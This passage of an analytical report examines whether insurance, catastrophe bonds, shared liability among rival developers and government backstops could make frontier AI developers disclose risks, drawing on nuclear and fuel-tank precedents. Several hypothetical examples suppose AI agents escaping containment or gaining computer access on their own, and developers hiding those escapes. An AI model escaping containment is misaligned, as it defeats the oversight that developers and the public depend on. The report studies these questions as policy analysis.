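AI Frontiers describes the opposing argument that insurers and investors estimate risk from past events, and that the data they would need for AI is very hard to get. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, says generative AI strains several of the usual conditions for insurability because the worst losses may be too large, the average loss may also be large, and the customer knows much more than the insurer. Satellite insurance is an imperfect comparison, because rockets failed often enough for insurers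 to learn from their mistakes. An insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for 30 years without finding out whether it had charged enough.

Nuclear insurance is the best evidence for Weil's side. Trout describes a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the risk that insurers seemed to expect. It found that they were charging as if each reactor had about a 1 in 400 chance of serious core damage each year. The latest official American report at the time had put the chance at 1 in 20,000. In 1992, a study of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. Premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been closer partly because they were cautious.

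Nuclear insurers could also tell which plants were more dangerous. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US reactors, employs nuclear engineers and adds surcharges based on its inspections. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a mostly private industry safety index. For disclosure, this matters more than the accuracy of the average premium, because it suggests that a specialised insurer can identify dangerous customers before a meltdown. But the inspectors already knew much of what a well-run reactor looks like. AI underwriters would have to learn what a well-run frontier developer looks like while the technology kept changing.

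Trout looked at nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism, and found that insurers priced the risks they knew about fairly well but suffered large losses from risks they hadn't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 reasonably well. Business-interruption insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily, and some learned in court that their policies covered pandemics. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies for free. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

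As Trout says, governments and markets didn't foresee these events either. He wants a mandate to require insurers to search systematically for new threats, so that fewer come as a surprise.

This is a good idea, but risks are easier to sort into known and unknown after the event. COVID-19 was a known risk to life insurers but surprised other insurers. An AI underwriter could likewise list "agents escape" as a risk and still overlook how an escape would lead to a large claim.

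The developer's own engineers will often be the first to see a new kind of failure. Underwriters can't ask about a problem they haven't thought of, so an engineer who answers every question on the application truthfully may never mention it. The policy would have to require the developer to report model behaviour that surprised its staff, even if it caused no damage and the insurer hadn't asked about it.

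## Whether insurers can pay for an AI catastrophe

Even an insurer that heard about every surprise could promise only as much money as it and its reinsurers have, which is very little compared with the damage frontier AI could cause. This shortfall also limits the pressure on developers, because an insurer has little reason to investigate losses it won't have to pay.

### How much cover exists

Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to the October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Journal that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, said these developers could afford billions of dollars of cover and were willing to buy it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits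 if investors think there is a shortage, but other evidence supports his claim.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure was disputed. Cover of $300 million would have paid a fifth of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic was then funding partly with its own money. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was considering insuring itself with some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised. As with a captive insurer, no outsider would then question OpenAI about its risks before agreeing to cover them.

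Anthropic told investors about the shortage in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a passage quoted in the National Law Review, Anthropic also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list many risks in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for staying silent, and the 93 pages are a bit like the data dumping that English insurers used to receive. But this warning fits what insurers themselves say.

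Trout expects insurers to stop selling coverage much above $500 million and estimates that the most they could cover is about $20 billion. At 8% of the limit, the middle of the range insurers quoted to him, a $500 million policy would cost $40 million a year. A $20 billion policy, if one were available, would cost $1.6 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that premium, since its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

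The largest developers may have more money than any group of insurers would put at risk for them. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, more than six times Trout's $20 billion. Anthropic's share sale in November then raised over $107 billion, including private placements, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that went to the company.

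Victims might not get much of this money, though. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $200 billion in assets, owing $300 billion to victims and another $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts. If they share the assets in proportion to their claims, victims get $100 billion. Money from a liability policy would generally go to victims alone, so insurance can still help people harmed by a rich developer.

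### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Businesses that use AI often have some cover for AI accidents without asking for it. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Silent cover may pay a victim, but the insurer never asked about AI before selling the policy.

Insurers have started to remove coverage for harm involving AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, one removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Under that wording, the AI need not be the only cause, so if a clinic's chatbot suggests the wrong dose and a nurse fails to check it, the insurer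 could try to refuse the whole claim. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion that may apply to almost any use or failure of AI.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, a count cited by Bloomberg Law. The count covers regulatory filings, not policies that contain an exclusion, and the same article describes the rollout as limited so far. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically, which doesn't mean it uses them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insisted on an exclusion.

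These exclusions could make a mandate slightly easier to satisfy. An insurer with thousands of policies that cover AI losses without mentioning them doesn't know how much one faulty model could cost it, so it may hesitate to insure the developer as well. Excluding those losses would free some of its money for a policy that covers AI explicitly. But a hospital whose policy excludes AI has no cover of its own for those losses, so its patients depend more on the developer's insurance.

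Executives' insurance could also affect what a developer records. The investor David Sacks, who belongs to a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could help enforce the voluntary White House accord. If staff reported a safety issue internally under the accord, he argued, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. This might make executives fix the problem, but it might also make them prefer that nobody recorded it.

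### Why correlated claims are harder to carry

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each policy has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $210 million will cover them in more than 999 years out of 1,000.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a flaw in the model hits them all. The insurer still pays an average of $100 million a year, but it owes $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others, so it needs access to $10 billion. If investors want 8% a year for keeping that money at risk, the insurer must collect about $900 million in premiums, or 9% of the policy limits. With independent claims, the same calculation gives about 1.2%.

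An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back its hurricane and earthquake policies, since they are all unlikely to have a bad year at once. Still, the example suggests that the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout may partly reflect the cost of capital, as well as their fear of the unknown.

Insurers can share a single $10 billion loss much more easily than many losses caused by the same faulty AI model. If a port explodes, 100 insurers that each took 1% of the risk pay $100 million each, and they all knew in advance that this was the most they could owe. But if a faulty model costs 1,000 of each insurer's customers an average of $10 million, each insurer owes $10 billion and together they owe $1 trillion. They can't pass the losses to one another because they are all in the same position, and their reinsurers would be in financial trouble too.

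Insurers might not know they were exposed, because a customer may buy software without knowing which model runs inside it. The National Law Review points out that an AI system can repeat one mistake across a whole customer base before anyone notices. A human employee usually gives bad advice to one customer at a time.

The policy limit caps the total that the developer's own insurer would owe for these thousands of losses. The businesses' insurers could pay their policyholders and then sue the developer to recover the money, but the developer's insurer would still owe no more than the limit. The limit makes it possible for an insurer to sell the developer a policy, but it leaves most of the loss to others.

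### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays for a disaster with money that investors have already handed over. Insurers use these bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose using them for frontier AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, which sells investors a $100 million bond and keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, the equivalent of a premium. If no catastrophe defined in the contract occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If one does, some or all of it goes towards the damage and the investors lose that amount.

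Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for taking a risk nobody understands well. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%, so the developer in the example might pay $12 million a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, together they could buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover for the whole industry. Trout thinks ordinary insurers might sell that much to one developer. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but $5 billion is only 4% of the damage done by Hurricane Katrina.

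AI bonds also have a disadvantage for investors that hurricane bonds mostly lack. An AI catastrophe would probably make technology shares fall, so investors would lose money on the bonds and their shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that some investors could buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. They also say that if the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, the risk could be higher than developers had assumed. It could equally be that investors didn't want bonds that would lose money when their shares did.

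Someone still has to examine the developer, but a fund that puts $5 million into the bond and expects to lose $100,000 a year won't spend $3 million reading agent logs. Reti and Weil propose that independent auditors feed their findings into a public safety index, which would set the coupon each developer pays. They think evaluators such as METR could supply much of what the index needs. Investors would depend on the index much as buyers of mortgage securities depended on rating agencies, and the auditors would lose nothing if the index were wrong.

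A false statement might cost the developer less than it saves. Suppose the developer hides its agents' escapes, so that the index puts the expected loss at 2% when it is really 4%. If the coupon is the expected loss plus a risk charge of five times that loss, an honest coupon would be 24%, or $24 million a year. The developer pays only $12 million, saving $12 million. If a catastrophe happens and the investors prove the lie, a court might make the developer repay their $100 million. But with a 4% chance of a catastrophe, those repayments would average at most $4 million a year. Because the risk charge is so much larger than the expected loss, the developer saves money by lying even if the investors are certain to prove it. Only an additional penalty, such as a prosecution for securities fraud, could change that.

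Bonds do better for victims because the money is set aside in advance and the contract can release it whether or not the developer told the truth. The speed of payment depends on the trigger. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to computers on its own beyond some threshold, would be faster, but the evidence might be in the developer's own logs. The developer would have a reason to produce it, since the bond would help pay its victims. Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on losses across the whole industry. Because payment wouldn't depend on whose model was responsible, this trigger would avoid arguments about responsibility but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

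### Making developers pay for each other

Rival developers have more money than catastrophe bond funds and know more about AI. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that rivals pay when a developer causes more damage than it can afford. He models this on the state associations that make insurers cover a failed competitor's claims. American nuclear law similarly makes reactor owners share losses.

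Suppose one developer causes $300 billion of damage and can pay $200 billion. Four other developers owe the remaining $100 billion. A formula gives them risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so they pay $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. If the developer that scored 4 had cut its score to 2, it would have paid $25 billion. Friedman suggests basing the scores on factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models, and revenue from AI.

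The rivals would have a strong reason to examine each other. If the chance of this accident is 0.5% a year, the rival with the highest score would expect to lose $200 million a year because of another developer's model. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would expect to lose $10 million a year, so the rival could justify spending 20 times as much as the insurer to find out whether that developer was skipping containment tests.

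But being liable for a rival's accident doesn't give a developer the right to read that rival's records. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements, share tools and accept outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. Some such agreement seems essential, because an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions, but rivals would remain liable for that developer's accidents.

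Friedman's formula leaves developers little room to lie, since outsiders can check revenue and, with a cloud provider's help, computing power. It also doesn't reward honesty, because a developer that hid 20 escapes would have the same score as one that reported them. Adding escapes to the formula would make the scores more accurate but would also give developers a reason to hide escapes.

Friedman would normally make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything, to discourage carelessness. Under that rule, a liar and an honest developer would both go bankrupt, so lying would bring no extra penalty. He allows exceptions where bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work or deliver the developer's staff and technology to a worse owner. The rivals' payments could then be loans that the developer must repay. He argues that any remaining moral hazard could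 be useful, because rivals who expect a developer to be careless will watch it more closely. Whether this helps depends on whether the rivals can act on what they see.

The rivals might also be short of money, because a catastrophe that bankrupted one developer could easily drive investors away from the others just as their bills for tens of billions arrived. If investigators were unsure whether an AI model had caused the damage, a finding that it hadn't would save all five developers money.

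### A government backstop

Only a government could pay for losses much beyond this, and the Wall Street Journal reports that some industry officials want the US government to do so. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed requiring developers to buy cover from the state, at prices that depend on their risk.

The developer in the earlier example, whose work carried a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, would save only about $1 million a year in premium by halving that chance under a $2 billion private policy. If the government promised to pay for the whole catastrophe and charged the developer the expected loss, the charge would be $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would then save the developer $500 million a year, the same amount that society gains.

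The government needs a source for the 0.1% figure. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers' own, and rewarding honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the fee depends on the average of 50 answers. A developer's expert who says 0.05% instead of 0.1% lowers the fee by $10 million, so a reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that, which may be manageable. But the developer could save far more by hiding its records from all the other experts. If everybody then honestly answers 0.05%, the fee falls by $500 million and nobody scores badly on the survey, because it can draw out what experts believe but not evidence they have never seen.

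After a catastrophe, a government could hardly refuse to pay victims because a developer had lied, and a bankrupt developer couldn't repay it, so the punishment for lying would have to come earlier. If a lie had a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to outweigh a $500 million saving from lying. A fine that large would take almost 14 years to accumulate at $1 million a day, the rate the FRONTIER Act sets for late incident reports. The threat of prison for lying to the government might be a stronger deterrent.

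Critics object that a government backstop weakens scrutiny, because insurers won't look closely at losses that taxpayers bear. Whether that happens depends on where the government's share begins. In the earlier comparison with auditors, overlooking weak containment cost an insurer with a $500 million policy $5 million a year, so it would pay $3 million for an investigation that could find the problem. If the government takes 80% of everything above the first $100 million, the insurer pays at most $180 million. Overlooking the problem then costs it only $1.8 million a year, so it would no longer pay for the investigation.

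Defenders of backstops reply that insurers still bear the first losses. If the government pays only above $500 million, the insurer in the example has as much reason to investigate as before. The federal terrorism programme does less to preserve this incentive. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant policies, but the government then pays 80% of the rest and charges nothing in advance.

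Trout lists "charity hazard", the expectation of a government rescue, among the things that make companies careless. If Congress would pay for an AI catastrophe even without a formal backstop, a backstop with a fee would at least make developers pay something beforehand. But officials would have to keep charging the fee through years in which nothing went wrong, while developers lobbied them to lower it.

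### Which losses create pressure to disclose

Suppose a legislature adopted all of these arrangements. An insurer pays the first $500 million, 100 bond funds share the next $500 million, and the developer then pays from its own $200 billion. After that, the four rivals pay up to $100 billion, and the government pays the rest. The table shows what each payer would lose on average if it failed to notice a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

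| Who pays | Average yearly loss from not noticing | Power over a developer that won't answer |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $500,000 | Can refuse to sell, which stops the developer operating under a mandate |
| Each bond fund | $5,000 | Can decline to buy the bond |
| The rival with the highest score | $40 million | None, unless the developers have an agreement or a mutual |
| The government | About $700 million | Can demand records by law |

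The insurer has the most direct commercial power but very little to lose from this catastrophe. It would investigate mainly because of more frequent accidents that do hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. If it put the 4% risk in the earlier examples at 1%, it would lose $15 million a year. Pressure from insurers could therefore work for losses of up to about $500 million in the present market. Trout's mandate would raise that limit to $2 billion or more, and the ceiling is probably $20 billion.

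For losses above the first insurer's limit, honest disclosure would depend on the government reusing what that insurer found. The logs that help the insurer price a $500 million accident are also some of the best evidence about a much larger one, so the government could base its fee on the insurer's assessment. But the developer would then have far more to gain by deceiving the insurer. A successful lie might save the developer $18 million in premium and another $500 million in government fees, while the insurer would have no more reason than before to catch the lie. The government would have to pay for a more thorough examination or send its own inspectors.

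## Whether insurance made other industries safer

Both the government and an insurer inspect American nuclear reactors, and the owners can't operate them without proving that they could pay for an accident. Trout uses these reactors as his main model for AI. But the insurer and the regulator worked on the same reactors at the same time, so the nuclear record can't show how much the insurer improved safety. The best evidence that insurance prevents accidents comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations.

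### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to a 2021 report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, the Act was meant to ensure that enough money was available for the public's claims and to remove barriers that kept private companies out of nuclear power. Judging it only by accident rates would be a little unfair, because it was mainly a way to get reactors built and victims compensated.

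The money comes in layers. The amounts below are from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations, with totals calculated from them.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158.026 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
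| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | Not fixed |

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.714 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that owners owe an equal share for every large reactor. They pay the same for a badly run reactor as for a well-run one, whereas Friedman's plan for AI developers would charge riskier companies more.

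Only the first layer, about 3% of the total, has a price that depends on safety. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) sells it. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the policy limit, compared with the 6% to 10% that insurers quoted to Trout for frontier AI.

The surcharge that ANI can add after an inspection depends on an Engineering Rating Factor, according to research by John Gudgel that Trout cites. The surcharge is probably a weak incentive, because even if a bad rating doubled the premium, the owner would pay only another $1.1 million a year, which is not much for a company that runs a nuclear power station.

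The inspections may matter more than the surcharge. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that its engineers collect information for underwriting and also recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful. Owners have good reason to take this advice seriously, because the NRC can suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without adequate cover. In a letter to a lawyer, American Nuclear Insurers (2021) described itself as probably the only American source of this insurance and said it covered every operating commercial reactor.

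The regulations let the owner show that it has "adequate resources" of its own instead of holding a policy. Trout wants to deny AI developers this option, but the nuclear industry ended up with a single outside insurer even though the law allowed the alternative.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is also a less exact precedent for forcing insurers into a pool than Trout suggests. He compares the threat of forced pooling to the way ANI was formed, but ANI calls itself a voluntary association and dates its founding to 1956, the year before the Act.

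### What Three Mile Island can and can't show

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. ANI already insured the plant's owners against claims by the public, and the system worked well as a way of compensating people. Insurance money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available in the first layer of coverage.

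The inspections had failed to prevent at least one accident, but that doesn't prove they were useless, because there might have been more accidents without them. Trout says this is hard to judge and that the sceptics "have a point".

After the accident, the NRC began to require insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, for cleaning up the reactor site itself. The industry founded a mutual insurer to provide this cover, and a body through which operators inspect each other's plants. Public hostility and stricter regulation also meant that another accident would cost the whole industry much more. If reactors became safer in the following years, any of these changes could have been the reason.

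American Nuclear Insurers insures all the operating commercial reactors in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates all of them. Researchers therefore can't separate the insurer's effect from the regulator's by comparing reactors that the insurer inspected with similar reactors that it didn't.

Reddy and Trout also disagree about whether shared liability made the owners watch each other. In a blog post, Reddy argues that the owners set up their inspection body partly because another company's negligence could cost them money. Trout points out that Congress introduced the second layer in 1975, making each owner liable for the others' accidents, but the owners did not form a mutual or police themselves effectively until after Three Mile Island in 1979. Four years may have been too short, but the delay is a bad sign for Friedman's hope that liability for rivals' accidents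 would quickly lead AI developers to check on each other.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana

Most underground fuel tanks are at petrol stations. Older ones are bare steel, which rusts, and a leak can get into drinking water. Since 1988, federal rules have required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from an insurer or a state fund.

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's age or leak history, and a tax on fuel paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

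Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change. They had records from 1990 to 2003 of about 236,000 tanks, grouped by the station or other facility that owned them.

| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
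| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules required owners to replace or upgrade old tanks by the end of 1998. The researchers therefore subtracted the fall in Illinois from the fall in Michigan, a method called difference-in-differences. Illinois's rate fell by about 2.4 leaks per 100 facilities. If Michigan's had fallen by the same amount, it would have ended at about 4.1 instead of 2.56. The difference of about 1.5, or 23% of Michigan's original rate, is the estimated effect of private insurance. With about 26,000 facilities in the state, this comes to roughly 400 fewer leaks a year. Each leak cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, so Michigan avoided about $400 million in clean-up costs over eight years.

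The design avoids a problem that spoils many studies of insurance. An earlier study of Kansas banks, for example, found that banks with state deposit insurance failed more often than those without it. But the insurance might have made the banks reckless, or reckless banks might have been more likely to join. Tank owners had little choice about their insurance. While a state fund existed, almost all of them used it because it was so cheap, and after Michigan closed its fund they all had to buy cover elsewhere.

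Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to replace risky tanks. One large insurer's yearly premiums in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin and colleagues calculate that replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year earlier would cost an owner about $2,700 and could save about $3,300 in premiums. Under a state fund, the same owner would pay for the replacement without saving anything on premiums.

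Owners seem to have responded. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16% on average, while similar stations in Illinois hardly changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The ones Michigan lost were more prone to leaks, though it didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois did.

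The size of the effect is uncertain. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leaks had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, instead of by the same number, its rate would have ended at about 3.5. The effect of insurance would then be around 250 fewer leaks a year instead of 400. Also, only Michigan changed its system, and something else that affected leaks could have happened there at about the same time. The researchers wanted someone to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

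The study shows that insurance priced by risk was better than a state fund with a flat fee, but it doesn't show that insured companies are safer than companies that pay for their own accidents. The most direct lesson for AI is that if every developer paid the same fee for a government backstop, regardless of its safety record, the fee might do as little for safety as Michigan's old fund did.

Trout counts leaks from storage tanks among the catastrophic risks that insurance has reduced. A leak could ruin a small business, but leaks weren't rare. Before the switch, about one Michigan facility in 15 had a leak each year, which gave insurers more than 1,500 leaks a year to learn from in that state alone. The study is therefore good evidence about frequent, moderately expensive accidents, but much weaker evidence about an AI catastrophe.

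### Pollution, company directors and drivers

Other kinds of insurance have worse records. Trout cites two studies of pollution liability insurance in China. He reads Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) as finding that insurance made companies' pollution worse, and Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) as finding at best a weak improvement.

He thinks the difference is that these policies dealt with frequent, fairly minor pollution. This is plausible, because a factory saves money every day that it doesn't clean its waste. If an insurer pays when a neighbour complains, the factory has even less reason to stop. An AI developer might treat small break-ins by its agents the same way. Suppose better containment costs $3 million a year and would prevent 20 incidents a year that cost $200,000 each. An uninsured developer would save a net $1 million a year by paying for the containment. If an insurer covered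 half of each claim, the developer would save only $2 million in claims and would be better off without the containment, at least until its premium rose. A large deductible would solve this problem.

Directors' liability insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers over how they ran it. According to Trout, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith (2006) found that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. Many of these lawsuits accuse executives of misleading investors, so insurers had a financial stake in executives' honesty but apparently did little to ensure it. This should worry supporters of mandatory insurance for AI developers.

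Shauhin Talesh (2015) found a similar weakness in insurance against employees' discrimination claims. Insurers advised their customers mostly on how to avoid being sued, and much less on how to treat their staff well. This resembles the record of cyber insurers, whose lawyers kept investigators' findings out of writing.

Evidence from motor insurance suggests that close monitoring can make drivers safer. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that people drive less carefully once they have insurance. But Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied an American programme that offered drivers a possible discount if they let their insurer monitor them, and found that those who agreed became 30% safer. Trout cites both studies. Motor insurers already have a fairly good idea of which behaviour to discourage. An insurer that reads an AI developer's logs all year might have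 a similar effect, but it would need to know the same about developers.

### Which of these industries frontier AI resembles

Four features could explain why insurance helped in some of these industries and not in others. The ratings in this table are judgments, and the ones for Chinese pollution and company directors are rough.

| | Measurable hazard | Specialist insurer | Few large policyholders | Clear liability | Effect on safety |
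|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Fuel tanks | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Fewer leaks |
| Chinese pollution | Partly | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful | Weak or harmful |
| Company directors | No | Partly | No | No | Little monitoring |
| Frontier AI | Partly | Not yet | Yes | No | No evidence yet |

Trout expects insurance to work best with a specialist insurer and a few large customers, but leaks from Michigan's fuel tanks fell even though the state had several competing insurers and tens of thousands of facilities, many of them small businesses. The insurers could learn a lot from a tank's age and material, so they didn't need a team of engineers at every station. The law also made it clear who had to pay for a leak. A measurable hazard and clear liability may therefore matter more than a specialist insurer and a few large customers,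 though five industries are far too few to prove it.

Having small customers may even have helped. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines don't deter small companies enough because the companies can escape paying by going bankrupt. Insurance solves this problem by charging them in advance. The largest AI developers have this problem mainly with catastrophes.

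Frontier AI clearly has only one of the four features, a small number of large companies. A legislature could supply two more by adopting Trout's mandate, which would create a specialist insurer, and strict liability, which would make it clearer who has to pay. Strict liability wouldn't remove every dispute, though. Reddy points out that people can usually trace harm from a reactor back to the reactor, whereas a model's output might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps.

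No law can make the chance of an AI catastrophe easy to measure. An insurer can count escapes in a developer's logs, just as it can record a tank's age, but it has no data comparable to Michigan's thousands of leaks for estimating how much those escapes raise the risk of a catastrophe. Insurance therefore seems more likely to reduce ordinary break-ins than the worst outcomes, unless, as Weil expects, the same precautions prevent both.

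### Whether insured companies became more honest

Almost none of this evidence is about honesty. In the fuel tank study, for example, the data include only leaks that owners reported or inspectors found, so Michigan's leak rate could have fallen partly because owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down.

Concealment could explain the entire effect only if Michigan's owners hid more than a third of their leaks and Illinois's owners hid none. That seems unlikely. Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30% to 40% of their facilities every year. When an owner removed a tank, the state required a check for leaks, and a buyer would normally test the soil before buying a station.

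Owners also had little to gain from hiding a leak. An owner that reported a leak paid a deductible, typically $5,000 or $10,000, and a premium 10% to 20% higher. An owner that hid it risked a fine of $11,000 a day. The insurer could also rescind the policy for a false answer at renewal and leave the owner to pay for the clean-up. The researchers conclude that private insurance probably didn't increase concealment, but say they can't completely rule it out.

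If owners were honest, however, insurers deserve only part of the credit. Owners faced the daily fine, the inspections and the soil tests whether they had private insurance or used the state fund, and the state funds also required them to report leaks within a day. Private insurance added the threat of rescission, which encouraged honesty, and higher premiums after a leak, which discouraged it. An AI developer would be much more tempted to hide problems. In the earlier example, it saved $18 million a year by hiding its agents' escapes, and no equivalent of the soil test is required when a developer retires a model.

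Insurers may have helped owners find more leaks by offering discounts for better leak detectors and for using outside companies to watch for leaks. The researchers suggest this could have increased reporting, though finding more leaks would not in itself make owners honest about the ones they already knew of. AI insurers could likewise give discounts for monitoring that makes escapes harder to miss.

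The checks on removed tanks could test owners' honesty directly. A researcher could measure what share of removed tanks had leaked without a report from the owner, and compare how that share changed in Michigan and Illinois after 1995. Some of those owners wouldn't have known about their leaks, so the test would need to allow for differences in leak detectors. Yin, Kunreuther and White say that hard data on unreported leaks "remain elusive".

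The nuclear evidence is even less direct. ANI's ratings may match other inspectors' findings, but its engineers get their information by inspecting the plants, so a match wouldn't show that owners volunteer information.

A lawsuit after Three Mile Island is less encouraging. The plant's owner sued the company that had made the reactor, and damaging information about both of them started to come out. Trout reports that the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. These owners all had compulsory insurance and were liable for each other's accidents, but they still wanted to keep the details from the public.

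The data on monitored drivers come closest to showing that insurance brings out private information. Drivers who agreed to monitoring tended to be safer already, as the unravelling argument predicts for people who can prove they are low-risk. The discount gave more dangerous drivers no reason to tell the insurer how they drove.

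## Whether insurers would tell regulators what they learn

A developer could tell its insurer everything without the public learning any of it. In the earlier example, an insurer that heard about the agents' escapes would charge $24 million instead of $6 million. The developer would pay, the insurer would keep the logs, and a regulator that checked for compulsory cover would find a valid policy. Neither the regulator nor the public would hear about the escapes unless the insurer chose to report them or the law required it to.

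### Why insurers keep quiet

A developer is unlikely to give an insurer its logs without a confidentiality agreement. These agreements usually let the insurer disclose whatever a law or a court requires, so a legislature could fairly easily require insurers to report what they learn. Without such a law, an insurer that warned the regulator about a customer would break its contract, and would probably lose other customers too.

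The logs may also contain trade secrets, such as how the developer trains its models. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret, so the developer has another reason to limit who sees the logs. But this is mainly a reason not to publish them, since an official can read a trade secret without making it public.

Legal privilege probably matters less before an accident than after one. Privilege protects requests for legal advice, whereas an applicant gives its insurer technical facts to get a policy. After an accident, the developer's lawyers could use privilege to keep investigators' findings from the regulator, as companies' lawyers do after cyberattacks.

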